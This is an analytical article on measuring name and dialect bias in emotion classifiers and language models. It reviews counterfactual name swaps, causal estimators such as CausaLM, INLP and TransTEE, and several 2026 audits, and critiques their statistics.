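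But the effect is not proportional to the correlation. Between the gentle and aggressive versions, the race correlation grew 3.5-fold and the race effect nearly 13-fold. The gender correlation grew about as much as the race correlation, but the gender effect less than doubled. Almost identical planted correlations (0.242 and 0.245) produced effects of 0.345 for race and 0.210 for gender, and the paper does not explain why. The size of a name effect is therefore not a reliable estimate of how biased the training data were.

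Feder and colleagues computed the narrow intervals from the variation among individual effects, which covers the choice of test sentences but not the randomness in training. They list a single random seed, the number that fixes this randomness. Another seed would have produced a somewhat different classifier, perhaps with a different name effect. That hardly matters for the jump from 0.027 to 0.345, but it could matter for the step from 0.014 to 0.027, which looks secure only because the two intervals don't overlap.

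If the intervals are at the 95 percent level and cover about 6,700 test sentences, their width implies that the individual race effects in the balanced version had a standard deviation of about 0.08, roughly six times their mean. Because unsigned effects cannot fall below zero, a spread that wide means that the effect was very small for most sentences and large for a few. The large effects could plausibly come from the sentences with ambiguous emotion words, but the paper gives no breakdown by sentence.

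### Effects without any planted bias

In the balanced versions, names and moods were practically uncorrelated, yet swapping gender still moved 4.3 points of probability. Feder and colleagues take this as a sign that gender-related information from BERT's earlier training affected the mood classifier. That may be right, but a gender swap also changes more of the text than a race swap does, because it changes pronouns such as "she" as well as the name. This could account for part of the sixfold difference between the effects of gender (0.086) and race (0.014).

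The race figure of 0.014 may have nothing to do with race, because an unsigned effect is above zero whenever the classifier reacts to names at all. Suppose that each name shifts some probability between two moods, and that the size of the shift follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of just over 0.6 percentage points. Two names drawn at random will then differ by about 0.7 points on average, which gives an unsigned effect of about 0.014 even though the groups don't differ.

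The benchmark does not include same-group swaps, such as Sara for another European American name, which would be needed to tell whether 0.014 is more than this background level. Nor can 0.014 be compared directly with the differences of about 0.01 in the 2018 audit. The audit compared averages over 20 names, while the benchmark compares one name with one other in each sentence and takes absolute values, so the effects of individual names add up.

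A follow-up experiment by Lemberger and Saillenfest shows how high the background can be. They built a new corpus on the same plan, with 40,000 short texts and three groups, Asian American, Black and White. From North Carolina voter registrations, they selected names typical of one group and kept the rarest. In their aggressive version, 80 percent of the joy texts and 20 percent of the others had African American names. Their definition halves the sum of absolute differences, so their figures directly give the amount of probability moved.

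| Race swap, probability moved (percentage points) | Balanced | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Feder and colleagues | 0.7 | 17 |
| Lemberger and Saillenfest | 16.1 | 19.2 |

The two aggressive figures are close, but the balanced figures show that the classifiers absorbed different amounts of bias from the planted correlation. In the first experiment, nearly all of the effect appeared with the planted correlation. In the second, the classifier already moved 16 points without one, and planting added only about 3. For gender, the second experiment gave 15.9 points without planting and 22.5 with it.

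Several differences could explain the high background, including the rarer names, the third group and the classifier. Lemberger and Saillenfest left BERT's parameters unchanged and trained a simple classifier on a single summary of each text. This setup may have been sensitive to any change of wording. An unsigned effect of 0.16 in an unfamiliar system could therefore come from strong racial bias or occur without any.

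The unsigned effect also doesn't show the direction of the bias. Lemberger and Saillenfest tied joy to African American names, so their aggressive classifier would be expected to assign more joy to sentences with those names, the opposite of what most of the 2018 systems did. The effect could have been just as large if they had tied joy to White names instead.

### When the right answer is not zero

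The mood corpus has the advantage that a name should never matter, but in many realistic tasks a person's group is related to the correct answer through other facts. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such cases in *LIBERTy*. They wrote equations that link attributes such as race, education and work experience to an outcome, for instance a job applicant's quality, and had the language model GPT-4o turn each set of attributes into a text. To create a counterfactual, they change one attribute, use the equations to update everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text. The equations also give the attribute's true effect on the outcome, which serves as a target for models trained on these data.

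Toker and colleagues measured five models with a sum of absolute differences like the one in the mood experiment. On job applications, the true effect of race was 0.636. Three models trained on the data had effects of 0.522, 0.715 and 0.742, so one reacted too little to race and two too much. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, two general language models without this training, had smaller effects, 0.374 and 0.417. The researchers attribute the generally low sensitivity of these two models to the later stages of their training, in which developers try to reduce reliance on demographic attributes.

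One of their results does not fit this explanation. When predicting whether a nurse would experience violence at work, GPT-4o had the largest race effect of the five models, 0.724, compared with a true effect of 0.484. Part of any effect measured this way may again be background, because rewriting a text can change more than the attribute and its consequences.

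## Estimating the effect without paired sentences

Anyone who can swap a name and rerun the model can measure the name's effect directly. Feder and colleagues did this for their mood classifier, but only to check a method that estimates the effect from ordinary texts, each with one name and one output.

Methods that don't need paired sentences are useful because real texts often have no clean counterfactual. Changing a politician's name in a news article leaves that politician's party, topics and quotations in place, and changing those too means writing a different article. Feder and colleagues considered paying people to write counterfactuals, which is slow and expensive, and generating them automatically, which the language models of the time did badly. An auditor may also have only a log of past outputs from a model that its provider has since withdrawn.

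Another reason to avoid paired sentences is the number of requests they require. One swap doubles it, and trying twenty names multiplies it by twenty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Transformer Backbones for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation*, suggest using a small second model to predict the effects when the first model is slow to run. Neither reason applies to short template sentences and a small classifier, but these make a good test because the true effect is known.

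### Comparing group averages

The simplest estimate compares the model's average output for texts with one group's names to its average output for texts with the other's. Feder and colleagues use a version called CONEXP, for conditional expectation:

$$\text{CONEXP} = \sum_{k=1}^{5}\left|\,\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} p_k(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} p_k(x_i)\right|$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sentences with each group's names, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of sentences in them, and $p_k$ is the probability of mood $k$. The estimate is wrong when the two sets differ in anything besides the names, a problem known as confounding.

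In the aggressive version of the mood data, an extreme case, 90 percent of joy sentences and 10 percent of anger, fear and sadness sentences had women's names. A classifier that ignored names and labeled every sentence correctly would have a true gender effect of zero. But if the four moods were equally common, it would assign joy to 75 percent of the sentences about women and about 4 percent of those about men, so CONEXP would be about 1.4 out of a maximum of 2.

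Confounding is common in real text too. In *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, Frees and Pollack (2025) found that movie reviews containing the word "love" were 18.4 percent more likely to be positive. After adjusting for the rest of the review, they estimated that the word itself raised the probability by only 2.9 percent.

Feder and colleagues assigned names at random in the balanced mood data, so confounding should hardly matter. CONEXP was still far off. It was 0.08 for race, compared with a "ground truth" of 0.014, and 0.02 for gender, compared with 0.086. Chance explains part of the error. Random assignment gives one group a few more angry sentences than the other, and with about 6,700 test sentences that alone would produce a CONEXP of roughly 0.04. CONEXP also averages before taking absolute values, so opposite effects cancel, which they don't in the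 unsigned "ground truth". The 0.02 for gender could therefore be a fair estimate of a different quantity.

Some of the published CONEXP figures are doubtful. The confidence interval for race in the balanced data is given as 0.02 to 0.014, which puts the lower limit above the upper one and the estimate of 0.08 outside both. The upper limit was probably meant to be 0.14, which would put 0.08 in the middle. Zhang and colleagues reprint the same interval. The aggressive versions have a CONEXP of only 0.057 for gender and 0.19 for race, but a mostly accurate classifier should score above 1 if the test sentences contain the planted imbalance.

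### Removing group information from the representation

The mood classifier uses BERT to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called its representation, from which the final layer computes the mood probabilities. Researchers who can't edit the text can instead edit the representation so that it no longer indicates the person's race and measure how much the probabilities change.

INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection), a debiasing method from 2020, removes information about race from a model's representation. It trains a linear classifier to predict race from the representation, deletes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats both steps on what remains. Feder and colleagues applied INLP to their own classifier as a comparison.

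Their own method, CausaLM, retrains BERT before the mood classifier is added. To estimate the effect of race, they train BERT on four tasks at once. Two are its original tasks, predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The third is predicting the named person's gender, which keeps that information in the representation. The fourth is predicting race, and here the training pushes BERT to do worse. The combined loss, which training tries to lower, is:

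$$L = L_{\text{words}} + L_{\text{next}} + L_{\text{gender}} - \lambda L_{\text{race}}$$

Each term measures the errors on one task, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight race gets. Because of the minus sign, training changes BERT's parameters to make race harder to predict. At the same time, a small classifier on top of BERT is trained to predict race, so BERT has to remove any information about race that the classifier can still use. This is called adversarial training. Estimating the effect of gender uses the same loss with race and gender swapped.

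The gender task is there because race and gender may be correlated in the texts. If they are, removing race could also remove some information about gender, and the estimated race effect would include part of the gender effect.

Feder and colleagues then train one mood classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered one, and average the differences between their outputs. They call the result the textual representation-based average treatment effect, or TReATE:

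$$\text{TReATE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left|\,p_k(x_i) - p_k^{\text{altered}}(x_i)\right|$$

Both probabilities are for the same sentence $x_i$, so the calculation needs no counterfactual text.

| Attribute | Version | True effect | INLP | TReATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.591 | 0.046 |
| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.621 | 0.040 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.650 | 0.332 |
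| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.331 | 0.135 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.437 | 0.241 |

INLP's estimate for race in the balanced data is about 42 times the true effect. It also barely changes as the bias increases, rising by a tenth between the balanced and aggressive versions while the true effect grows 25-fold. Most of the estimate probably reflects information the mood classifier used, which INLP deleted along with race. Feder and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that INLP does nothing to preserve other attributes.

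TReATE is never off by more than 0.039, and it captures the large jump in the race effect. It is less reliable for small effects. From the balanced to the gentle version, its race estimate falls slightly while the true effect nearly doubles. Some of the 0.046 may come from training the two classifiers separately, since they would disagree a little about the same sentence regardless of how their representations differ.

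TReATE also differs slightly from a swap because it compares a sentence about Darnell with the same sentence stripped of racial information, rather than with a sentence about Adam. If African American names move a classifier's output by 0.1 in one direction and European American names move it by 0.1 in the other, a swap has an effect of 0.2 but removing race has an effect of only 0.1. The two measures match closely in the table for this corpus, but their definitions do not guarantee that they will elsewhere.

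A researcher who doesn't know the true effect can at least check whether the removal worked. Classifiers trained to recover gender from the altered representation did only slightly better than chance. Race was harder to remove. Accuracy on the attributes meant to be kept fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Removing race also raised the accuracy of the mood classifier trained on the aggressive data from 92.2 to 97.0 percent on balanced sentences.

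CausaLM requires race and gender labels for the training texts and access to the model's parameters. An auditor who can only send requests to a commercial model cannot use it.

### Predicting the output with a second model

TransTEE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, needs only the first model's inputs and outputs. For each sentence $x_i$ they record the treatment $t_i$, which is the group of the name, and the first model's output $y_i$. They then train a second network, $\mu$, to predict the output from the sentence and the treatment by minimizing the squared error:

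$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - \mu(x_i, t_i)\big)^2$$

After training, the second network can predict an output for each sentence under both treatments, and the average difference is the estimated effect:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mu(x_i, 1) - \mu(x_i, 0)\big]$$

TransTEE uses the transformer, the architecture behind BERT, so that the treatment can interact with separate parts of the input. The older estimators in the comparison, such as TarNet, DRNet and VCNet, use simpler networks.

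All these estimators require overlap: any kind of text must have some chance of occurring with either group's names. If texts about one topic only ever mention people from one group, the data don't show how the model would respond to those texts with the other group's names, and the second network has to extrapolate. Frees and Pollack describe how poor overlap affects a common alternative, which weights each text by the inverse of the probability of its treatment given its other words. A text whose treatment had a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. In long texts many probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so a few texts can dominate the result.

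Lin and colleagues describe a trade-off between fidelity and overlap when summarizing the surrounding text. A detailed summary predicts the outcome well, but it also tends to reveal the treatment, which leaves few comparable texts. A sparse summary has better overlap but may omit a confounder.

Names are an extreme case of this problem. If the sentence given to the second network still contains "Darnell", the name determines the group, so the groups have no overlap. If the researchers delete the name, the network cannot learn how "Darnell" in particular affects the first model's output.

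Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the balanced data, reusing the true effects that Feder and colleagues had measured:

| Method | Race (true effect 0.014) | Gender (true effect 0.086) |
|---|---|---|
| TransTEE | 0.0174 | 0.013 |
| TarNet | 0.005 | 0.0067 |
| DRNet | 0.006 | 0.0088 |
| VCNet | 0.003 | 0.0085 |
| TReATE | 0.046 | 0.125 |
| CONEXP | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ANU | 0.093 | 0.184 |
| CausalBERT | 0.213 | 0.179 |
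| INLP | 0.591 | 0.313 |

The paper presents TransTEE as the best of the treatment-effect estimators, a group that excludes TReATE, CONEXP and INLP. Its estimates are the closest in that group for both gender and race, and for race they are the closest of any method. For gender, however, TransTEE is off by 0.073, compared with 0.039 for TReATE and 0.066 for CONEXP, the crude difference between group averages.

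TransTEE's race estimate may be accurate partly by luck. The true gender effect is six times the race effect, but TransTEE gives nearly the same small estimate for both, with race slightly higher. An estimator that always returned about 0.015 would have done as well. Results for the gentle and aggressive versions could show whether TransTEE responds to bias, but the comparison covers only the balanced version.

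The estimates and the true values may also use different formulas. Zhang and colleagues define the ATE as signed, while the true values are unsigned. If their estimates are signed, 0.013 could be right for a gender effect whose direction varies between sentences, and comparing it with 0.086 would be a mistake.

### The most affected sentences

A second network estimates an effect for every sentence as well as the average. Zhang and colleagues list the ten sentences with the largest estimated effects and ten with the smallest. Some entries from the race list:

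| Sentence (shortened) | Replacement name | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation with Shereen was cry | Katie | 0.9976 |
| Darnell made me feel uneasiness | Josh | 0.6853 |
| Alonzo made me feel unease | Roger | 0.4877 |
| I made Jack feel angry | Jamel | 0 |
| Andrew feels irritated | Torrance | 0 |

The paper labels these values "ATE" (average treatment effect), but each is the effect on a single sentence. Individual effects can be this large even when the average is close to zero. For example, if the effect were 0.7 on 2 percent of sentences and zero on the rest, the average would be 0.014, which is the true race effect in the balanced data.

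Zhang and colleagues point out that the most affected sentences are shorter than the least affected ones, averaging 12 words against 14.7 in the race list and 11 against 17.6 in the gender list. They also point out that in the race list, the name tends to come at the beginning of the most affected sentences and in the middle of the least affected ones. Eight of the top ten start with the name, and none of the bottom ten do. The gender list does not show this pattern, since none of its top ten sentences starts with a name.

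The emotion words may be a better explanation. All ten of the least affected race sentences contain "fearful", "angry" or "irritated", each of which clearly belongs to one mood. The most affected ones contain words such as "uneasiness", "pity", "dismay" and "revulsion", which are less clear-cut or fit awkwardly into the template. A name can more easily change the classifier's answer when the emotion word leaves some doubt. Comparing sentence lengths between the two lists is itself a comparison of group averages, and length may be correlated with word choice.

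The individual values are also rough. One pair of sentences appears twice in the gender list, with an estimated effect of 0.639 when the sentence about Roger is the original and 0.511 when the sentence about Amanda is. The size of a real difference between two outputs cannot depend on which comes first. Both values are positive even though the order is reversed, so the list apparently gives sizes without directions, and we can't tell from it whether the model assigned more fear to Darnell's sentence or to Josh's. Some printed pairs also differ in more than the name. In one, Adam walks to the school and Terrence to the hairdresser, and another contains the garbled phrase "Jack revulsione me feel".

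Picking the ten largest of thousands of noisy estimates also favors those that are too high. The list is therefore most useful for deciding which sentences to test. Running the first model on both versions of the Darnell sentence takes two requests and measures the effect directly.

### Rewriting texts with a language model

Language models can now write the counterfactuals that Feder and colleagues could not produce. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o rewrite texts to change only one attribute. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost about $60.

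The rewrites often change more than they should. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to reviews that started with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review started with a vowel. They scored the results with a reward model, a program that rates the quality of responses. One review scored −7.6 with its typos. GPT-4o corrected them while changing the opening, and the score rose to −5.6. The typos were responsible for the 2-point difference, but comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score.

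Their solution is to rewrite the text again, back to its original attribute, and compare the two rewrites:

$$\delta = f(x'') - f(x')$$

where $x'$ is the first rewrite, $x''$ is the rewrite of the rewrite, and $f$ is the score. The review with the typos scored −5.6 both times, which correctly gives an effect of zero. Reber and colleagues also tested a sentiment classifier on 9,374 reviews that they had selected so that longer reviews were more often positive. The difference between group averages grew with this correlation, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

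In a template sentence, search and replace changes only the name, so no correction is needed. Double rewriting could help with longer texts, where pronouns, relatives or other details have to change with the name. But the unwanted changes cancel only if they are equally likely in both directions. For example, spelling corrections cancel if a language model makes them in every rewrite, but if it adds slang only when it changes Adam to Darnell, the effect of the slang stays in the estimate.

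Toker and colleagues tested single rewrites on their own benchmark, in which changing an applicant's race also changes attributes that depend on it, such as education. They scored each method by the distance between its estimates and the true individual effects, where 0 is perfect. On job applications, language-model rewrites scored 0.52. Matching, which finds a similar existing text with the other value of the attribute, scored 0.35 in its best version. LEACE, a newer method than INLP for removing information from representations, had the worst score of all, 0.65, but they tested it only on disease detection.

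Earlier research on human-edited restaurant reviews had found the opposite, that rewrites did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human edits well, but that in their benchmark such edits miss the further changes that follow from a different race. Measuring a name effect is closer to the restaurant case, because education and everything else in the text stay fixed. A matched application from someone with different schooling would add a difference that the name swap is meant to exclude.

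## Two audits of current language models by name

In 2026 two large audits used name swaps to test general language models. One had models judge a stranger from a short introduction, and the other had them summarize résumés. Törnberg ran the first between January and March on 19 models from nine organizations. Eight of the models are OpenAI's, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and the rest include Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.

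### Thirty-nine questions about a stranger

Each text is a greeting followed by two sentences, for example "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg put together 211 of these from a pool of sentences screened for words that would give away an answer. The paper says the texts are 80 to 200 words long, but this example has 13. The speakers introduce themselves, so the writer is also the named person, which avoids the confusion in the 2018 corpus about whose emotion a system should score.

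For each text, a model had to answer 1 if a description was at least 51 percent likely to be true of the person, and 0 otherwise. The 39 descriptions range from "hireable" and "intelligent" to "lazy". Six concern character: "aggressive", "emotional", "gossipy", "passive", "irrational" and "angry person". The texts contain almost no information relevant to most of the descriptions. For example, if a text says that somebody likes quiet moments at home, the model has little except the name to help it guess whether that person is aggressive. This makes the design good at exposing associations, but it probably also gives names more influence than they would have in a text that contained the answer.

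In every round, a model judged 30 pairs of texts per question, each pair with one minority name and one White name of the same gender. Sixteen models completed 100 rounds and three completed 50, giving about 4 million answers in total. Most models therefore judged 3,000 pairs per question, or about 750 for each of the four minority groups if the pairs were evenly split. In that case, a gap of 0.012 amounts to nine extra "yes" answers in 750.

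The models returned one numbered line per text, so each request apparently contained many texts. If both versions of a text were in the same request, a model could have kept its answers consistent, which would make the measured gaps too small.

### Names chosen by an embedding model

The candidate names came from voter registrations in six Southern states. Because many first names are common in several groups, Törnberg ranked them with an OpenAI embedding model. Each group got an anchor, the average embedding of phrases such as "Black American community". The distinctiveness of a name $n$ from group $g$ is its similarity to its own group's anchor minus its similarity to the closest other anchor:

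$$D(n) = \cos(v_n, a_g) - \max_{h \neq g} \cos(v_n, a_h)$$

Here $v_n$ is the embedding of the name, $a_g$ is the anchor of the name's own group, and $a_h$ is the anchor of another group. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. After further filtering, the final 200 names were the 20 most distinctive men's names and the 20 most distinctive women's names in each of five groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab).

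This procedure selects names that one language model strongly links with a group, then tests whether that link affects other models' output. It probably finds larger effects than typical names would produce, since many Black Americans have first names that are common in every group.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice and signaled the user's race in several ways, including by name. They also asked the models to infer the user's race. Across the signals, the advice generally varied more with the race a model inferred than with the race the signal was meant to convey. Names often failed to convey the intended race. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black in 8.6 to 35.6 percent of the prompts with Black-associated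 names, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 did so in 4.7 to 11.2 percent.

The embedding method also assigned some names to unlikely groups. The Arab list includes Arlene, Shari and Rajesh, and the Black list includes Harriet, Chadwick and Bryant. Names that a model doesn't link with the intended group would pull the measured effect toward zero.

### Aggression, anger and warmth

The questions closest to emotion gave these gaps (minority minus White):

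| Names | Description | Mean gap | Models with a gap in that direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Aggressive | +0.012 | 18 of 19 | 1 |
| Black | Emotional | −0.011 | At most 16 of 19 | 1, in the opposite direction |
| Black | Warm | −0.023 | 18 of 19 | 0 |
| Arab | Aggressive | +0.002 | 7 of 19 | 1 |
| Arab | Emotional | +0.019 | 16 of 19 | 1 |
| Arab | Angry person | −0.024 | 18 of 19 | 3 |
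| Arab | Warm | −0.024 | 16 of 19 | 0 |
| Asian | Warm | −0.025 | 18 of 19 | 0 |

Some of these gaps match stereotypes, such as the higher aggression ratings for Black names. But the clearest result about anger, that models were less likely to call a person with an Arab name angry, does not. No model showed a significant gap for Black names on "angry person". The 2018 systems mostly gave higher anger scores to sentences with African American names, but they were scoring sentences, not a person's character.

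A gap of 0.012 could mean a rise from 1 percent to 2.2 percent, which more than doubles the rate, or from 50 percent to 51.2 percent, which hardly anyone would notice. A rate near 50 percent seems unlikely for texts this mild.

Törnberg ran 2,964 significance tests, one for each combination of 19 models, 39 questions and four minority groups. Of these, 116 (3.9 percent) were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict than the Bonferroni method of the 2018 audit. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, usually to 5 percent, which would be about six of the 116. Törnberg also classes 28 of the 116 as specific to particular models, because fewer than 12 of the 19 models had a gap in the same direction.

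### Self-discipline and hireability

Black names reduced the yes-rate for "self-disciplined" by 0.060, five times the gap for "aggressive". The drop appeared in 18 models and was significant in seven. The rate was also lower for the other minority groups, by 0.026 for Arab, 0.028 for Hispanic and 0.031 for Asian names.

The four gaps that Törnberg describes as a universal penalty on minority names all use the same 40 White names for comparison, so anything unusual about that list would affect all of them. If names such as John and Susan suggest self-discipline because they are familiar or old-fashioned, every other group will appear to score lower by about the same amount. The extra 0.03 for Black names would still need another explanation.

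The direction reverses for hireability. All 19 models were more likely to call people with Arab names hireable than people with White names. The mean gap was 0.076, the largest average effect in the experiment, and it was significant in 12 models. The gap for Black names was 0.031, positive in all 19 models but not significant in any of them. Asian names had a gap of 0.030, and Hispanic names had almost no gap. In the 2004 résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, by contrast, employers favored the White names.

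Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models to avoid this well-known form of discrimination and overcorrected. The experiment does not test this explanation, and the pattern fits it only partly, because the best-known hiring audits concern Black names, but the gap for Arab names is more than twice as large as the gap for Black names.

The reversal was much weaker in the newer audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, which used 2026 models and full applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, Black names raised ratings by 0.047 on a scale from 1 to 5 and changed the shortlisting rate by −0.2 percentage points (confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2). That interval excludes Törnberg's gap of 3.1 points. Either the newer models react less to names, or a name matters less when a model has an actual application to judge.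 The two audits differ in both respects, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What 18 of 19 models are worth as evidence

Only one model had a significant gap on "aggressive" for Black names, so Törnberg's case depends on the gaps having the same sign across models. If the models were independent and each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of at least 18 of 19 gaps having the same sign would be about 1 in 13,000.

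But the models are not independent. Their developers train them on much of the same text, and eight of the 19 come from one company. The cost of such overlap can be estimated with a formula for the number of independent votes that a group of correlated voters is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged how two sentences relate logically. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

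Correlations are higher between models from the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shopping, measured 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Of the 171 pairs among Törnberg's 19 models, 32 share a developer. If the *SynthAVE* correlations held for these pairs, the average would be 0.38. The 19 models would then be equivalent to about 2.4 independent votes, and even two independent votes agree half the time by chance when both outcomes are equally likely.

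The correlation may be even higher when models judge people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models from different companies had an average correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was higher between more accurate models. Mistakes in the human ratings may explain part of this correlation, because each one counts as an error for every model.

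These figures don't transfer directly because they describe errors on single items, while the direction of a name gap summarizes hundreds of pairs. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects and on the models and questions chosen. So 2.4 is only a rough indication, useful for only some questions about the 19 models.

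All 19 models count as evidence of whether current models share this tendency, because each was tested directly. This is true even if the tendency comes from shared training data, in which case switching to another model won't help. The agreement between models also makes chance a poor explanation. One model could easily give nine extra "yes" answers in 750 by luck, but the same luck would have to recur in 18 models.

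Agreement among the 19 models is much weaker evidence that race is the cause, because every model was tested on the same 40 Black names, 40 White names and 211 texts. If the Black names happened to suggest something besides race that models associate with aggression, all 19 would respond to it. Testing different names might reveal this mistake, but testing more models would not.

### The same message in another dialect

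Törnberg also tested African American Vernacular English, or AAVE, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. One of its features is "be" for habitual actions, as in "I be out every Friday". The experiment used 15 introductions and 20 short messages, each in Standard American English and in AAVE. To write the AAVE versions, Törnberg applied nine documented features to the standard ones. The introductions matched some of those in the names experiment, so the results can be set side by side:

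| Description | Black names compared with White names | AAVE compared with Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |

On the first two descriptions, the dialect gap is more than thirty times the name gap. On hireability the two gaps run in opposite directions, so a model that slightly favors a Black-associated name can still heavily penalize the dialect. In some models the answers reversed almost completely between dialects. Llama 4 Maverick labeled the tone professional in 94 percent of the standard introductions and in none of the AAVE ones. It also linked 22 percent of the AAVE introductions, and none of the standard ones, with prison.

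The questions about anger and toxicity used the 20 messages, which all express confrontation or frustration. AAVE raised the yes-rate for anger by 0.153 on average. The rate rose in all 19 models, significantly in nine. The yes-rate for toxicity rose by 0.091. No comparable test exists for names, because models in the names experiment judged whether a mild introduction came from an angry person, while here they judged anger in messages that already contained some.

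Changing the dialect also alters a text much more than changing a name, because it affects words and grammar throughout. One of the nine features, "real" as an intensifier, could make a message sound stronger if the standard version had no equivalent. If informal grammar affects a model's assessment of professional tone, that assessment is also based on something in the text, even if the standard applied is unfair to AAVE speakers.

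### False anger in real tweets

When a model gives different answers to matched texts, someone has to judge the emotion in the text to determine which answer is wrong. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected such judgments for 875 tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. They scored each tweet for its density of AAVE features and chose about half from the high end. The labels for those tweets came only from three African American annotators fluent in AAVE, while all 12 annotators contributed to the labels for the rest.

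The main measure is the false positive rate, the share of tweets without anger that a system labels as angry. For SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, the rate was 25 percent on tweets with few AAVE features and 60 percent on tweets with many. GPT-4o-mini's average rate was much lower than SpanEmo's, at 12 percent, but it was 2.8 times as high on tweets with many AAVE features as on tweets with few. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in tweets with many AAVE features.

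SpanEmo's rates are high partly because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever its score reached 0.05. They used the same threshold for both kinds of tweet, so it doesn't explain why one rate is more than double the other.

Different people wrote these tweets about different things, so the gap is not a causal effect of dialect. Profanity probably contributes to it. Two of the AAVE features that Dorn and colleagues counted involve profanity or slurs, and the systems and the annotators who didn't speak AAVE relied on these more heavily than the AAVE speakers did. The labels also come from few people, with only one annotator for about a quarter of the AAVE-heavy tweets. But the AAVE speakers tended to see more anger than the other annotators, which should have reduced the number of false positives.

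### What a name test misses

A test that swaps only names would have detected none of this. Most tweets and many customer messages don't mention their author's name, but all of them are written in some variety of English. Even when a name is present, the dialect may matter more than the name.

Tonneau and colleagues compared the two signals in the same requests for advice, recording how much each signal changed a model's answer to each of thousands of prompts. The changes caused by Black names and White names correlated at about 0.99. The changes caused by AAVE correlated at only about 0.49 with those caused by other signals of a Black user. Results from three different name lists also correlated at about 0.99, but since this is no higher than the correlation between Black and White names, it mostly reflects how models respond to having any name in the prompt.

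Dialect can also affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't infer the user's race. OLMo 2 never inferred from AAVE that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. It seems to have reacted to the wording itself. A name test can't detect this effect because it doesn't change the wording.

### Nearly a million résumé summaries

The second audit, *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), examines what models write about a person. The researchers built 1,073 artificial résumés from official US job descriptions and matched them with real job postings. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Qwen 2.5) summarized each résumé for a posting under eight names, one male and one female from each of four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). They ran everything twice with different random seeds and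 analyzed 928,568 summaries.

The first three sentences of each four-sentence summary report the applicant's experience, and the fourth assesses how well it fits the job. The instructions required neutral pronouns, and 99.6 percent of the summaries left out the first name. Any difference in tone therefore comes from how the model described the applicant, not from a name in the summary.

To measure tone, Nghiem and colleagues used VADER, a program that scores sentiment from −1 to 1 with a list of rated words. They tested for name effects by shuffling names within each set of eight summaries that share a résumé, posting, model and seed. The test takes four steps:

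1. Average the sentiment scores for each of the eight race and gender groups, and compute the variance of the eight averages, $T = \text{Var}(\bar{s}_1, \dots, \bar{s}_8)$.
2. Within every set of eight summaries, reassign the eight names at random and compute $T$ again.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Take the share of shuffles in which $T$ is at least as large as in the real data. This share is the p-value.

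If names have no influence, the real assignment is equivalent to another random shuffle, so its $T$ should be typical of the shuffled values. The large differences between résumés don't distort the test, because scores are shuffled only within each résumé.

With about 29,000 sets per model, the test can detect tiny differences. It found significant ones for Llama and Gemma but not for GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. But the largest difference between any two of the eight averages was less than 0.01 for every model. VADER would miss some changes, though. It could give "led the team" and "can support the team" the same score, while a recruiter would read them differently.

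### Changes in the evaluative sentence

The wording did change somewhat. Nghiem and colleagues measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Changing the name lowered this overlap more than changing the random seed did. For the evaluative sentence, the extra drop was 0.050 to 0.056 in the three open models, but only 0.004 in GPT-4o-mini.

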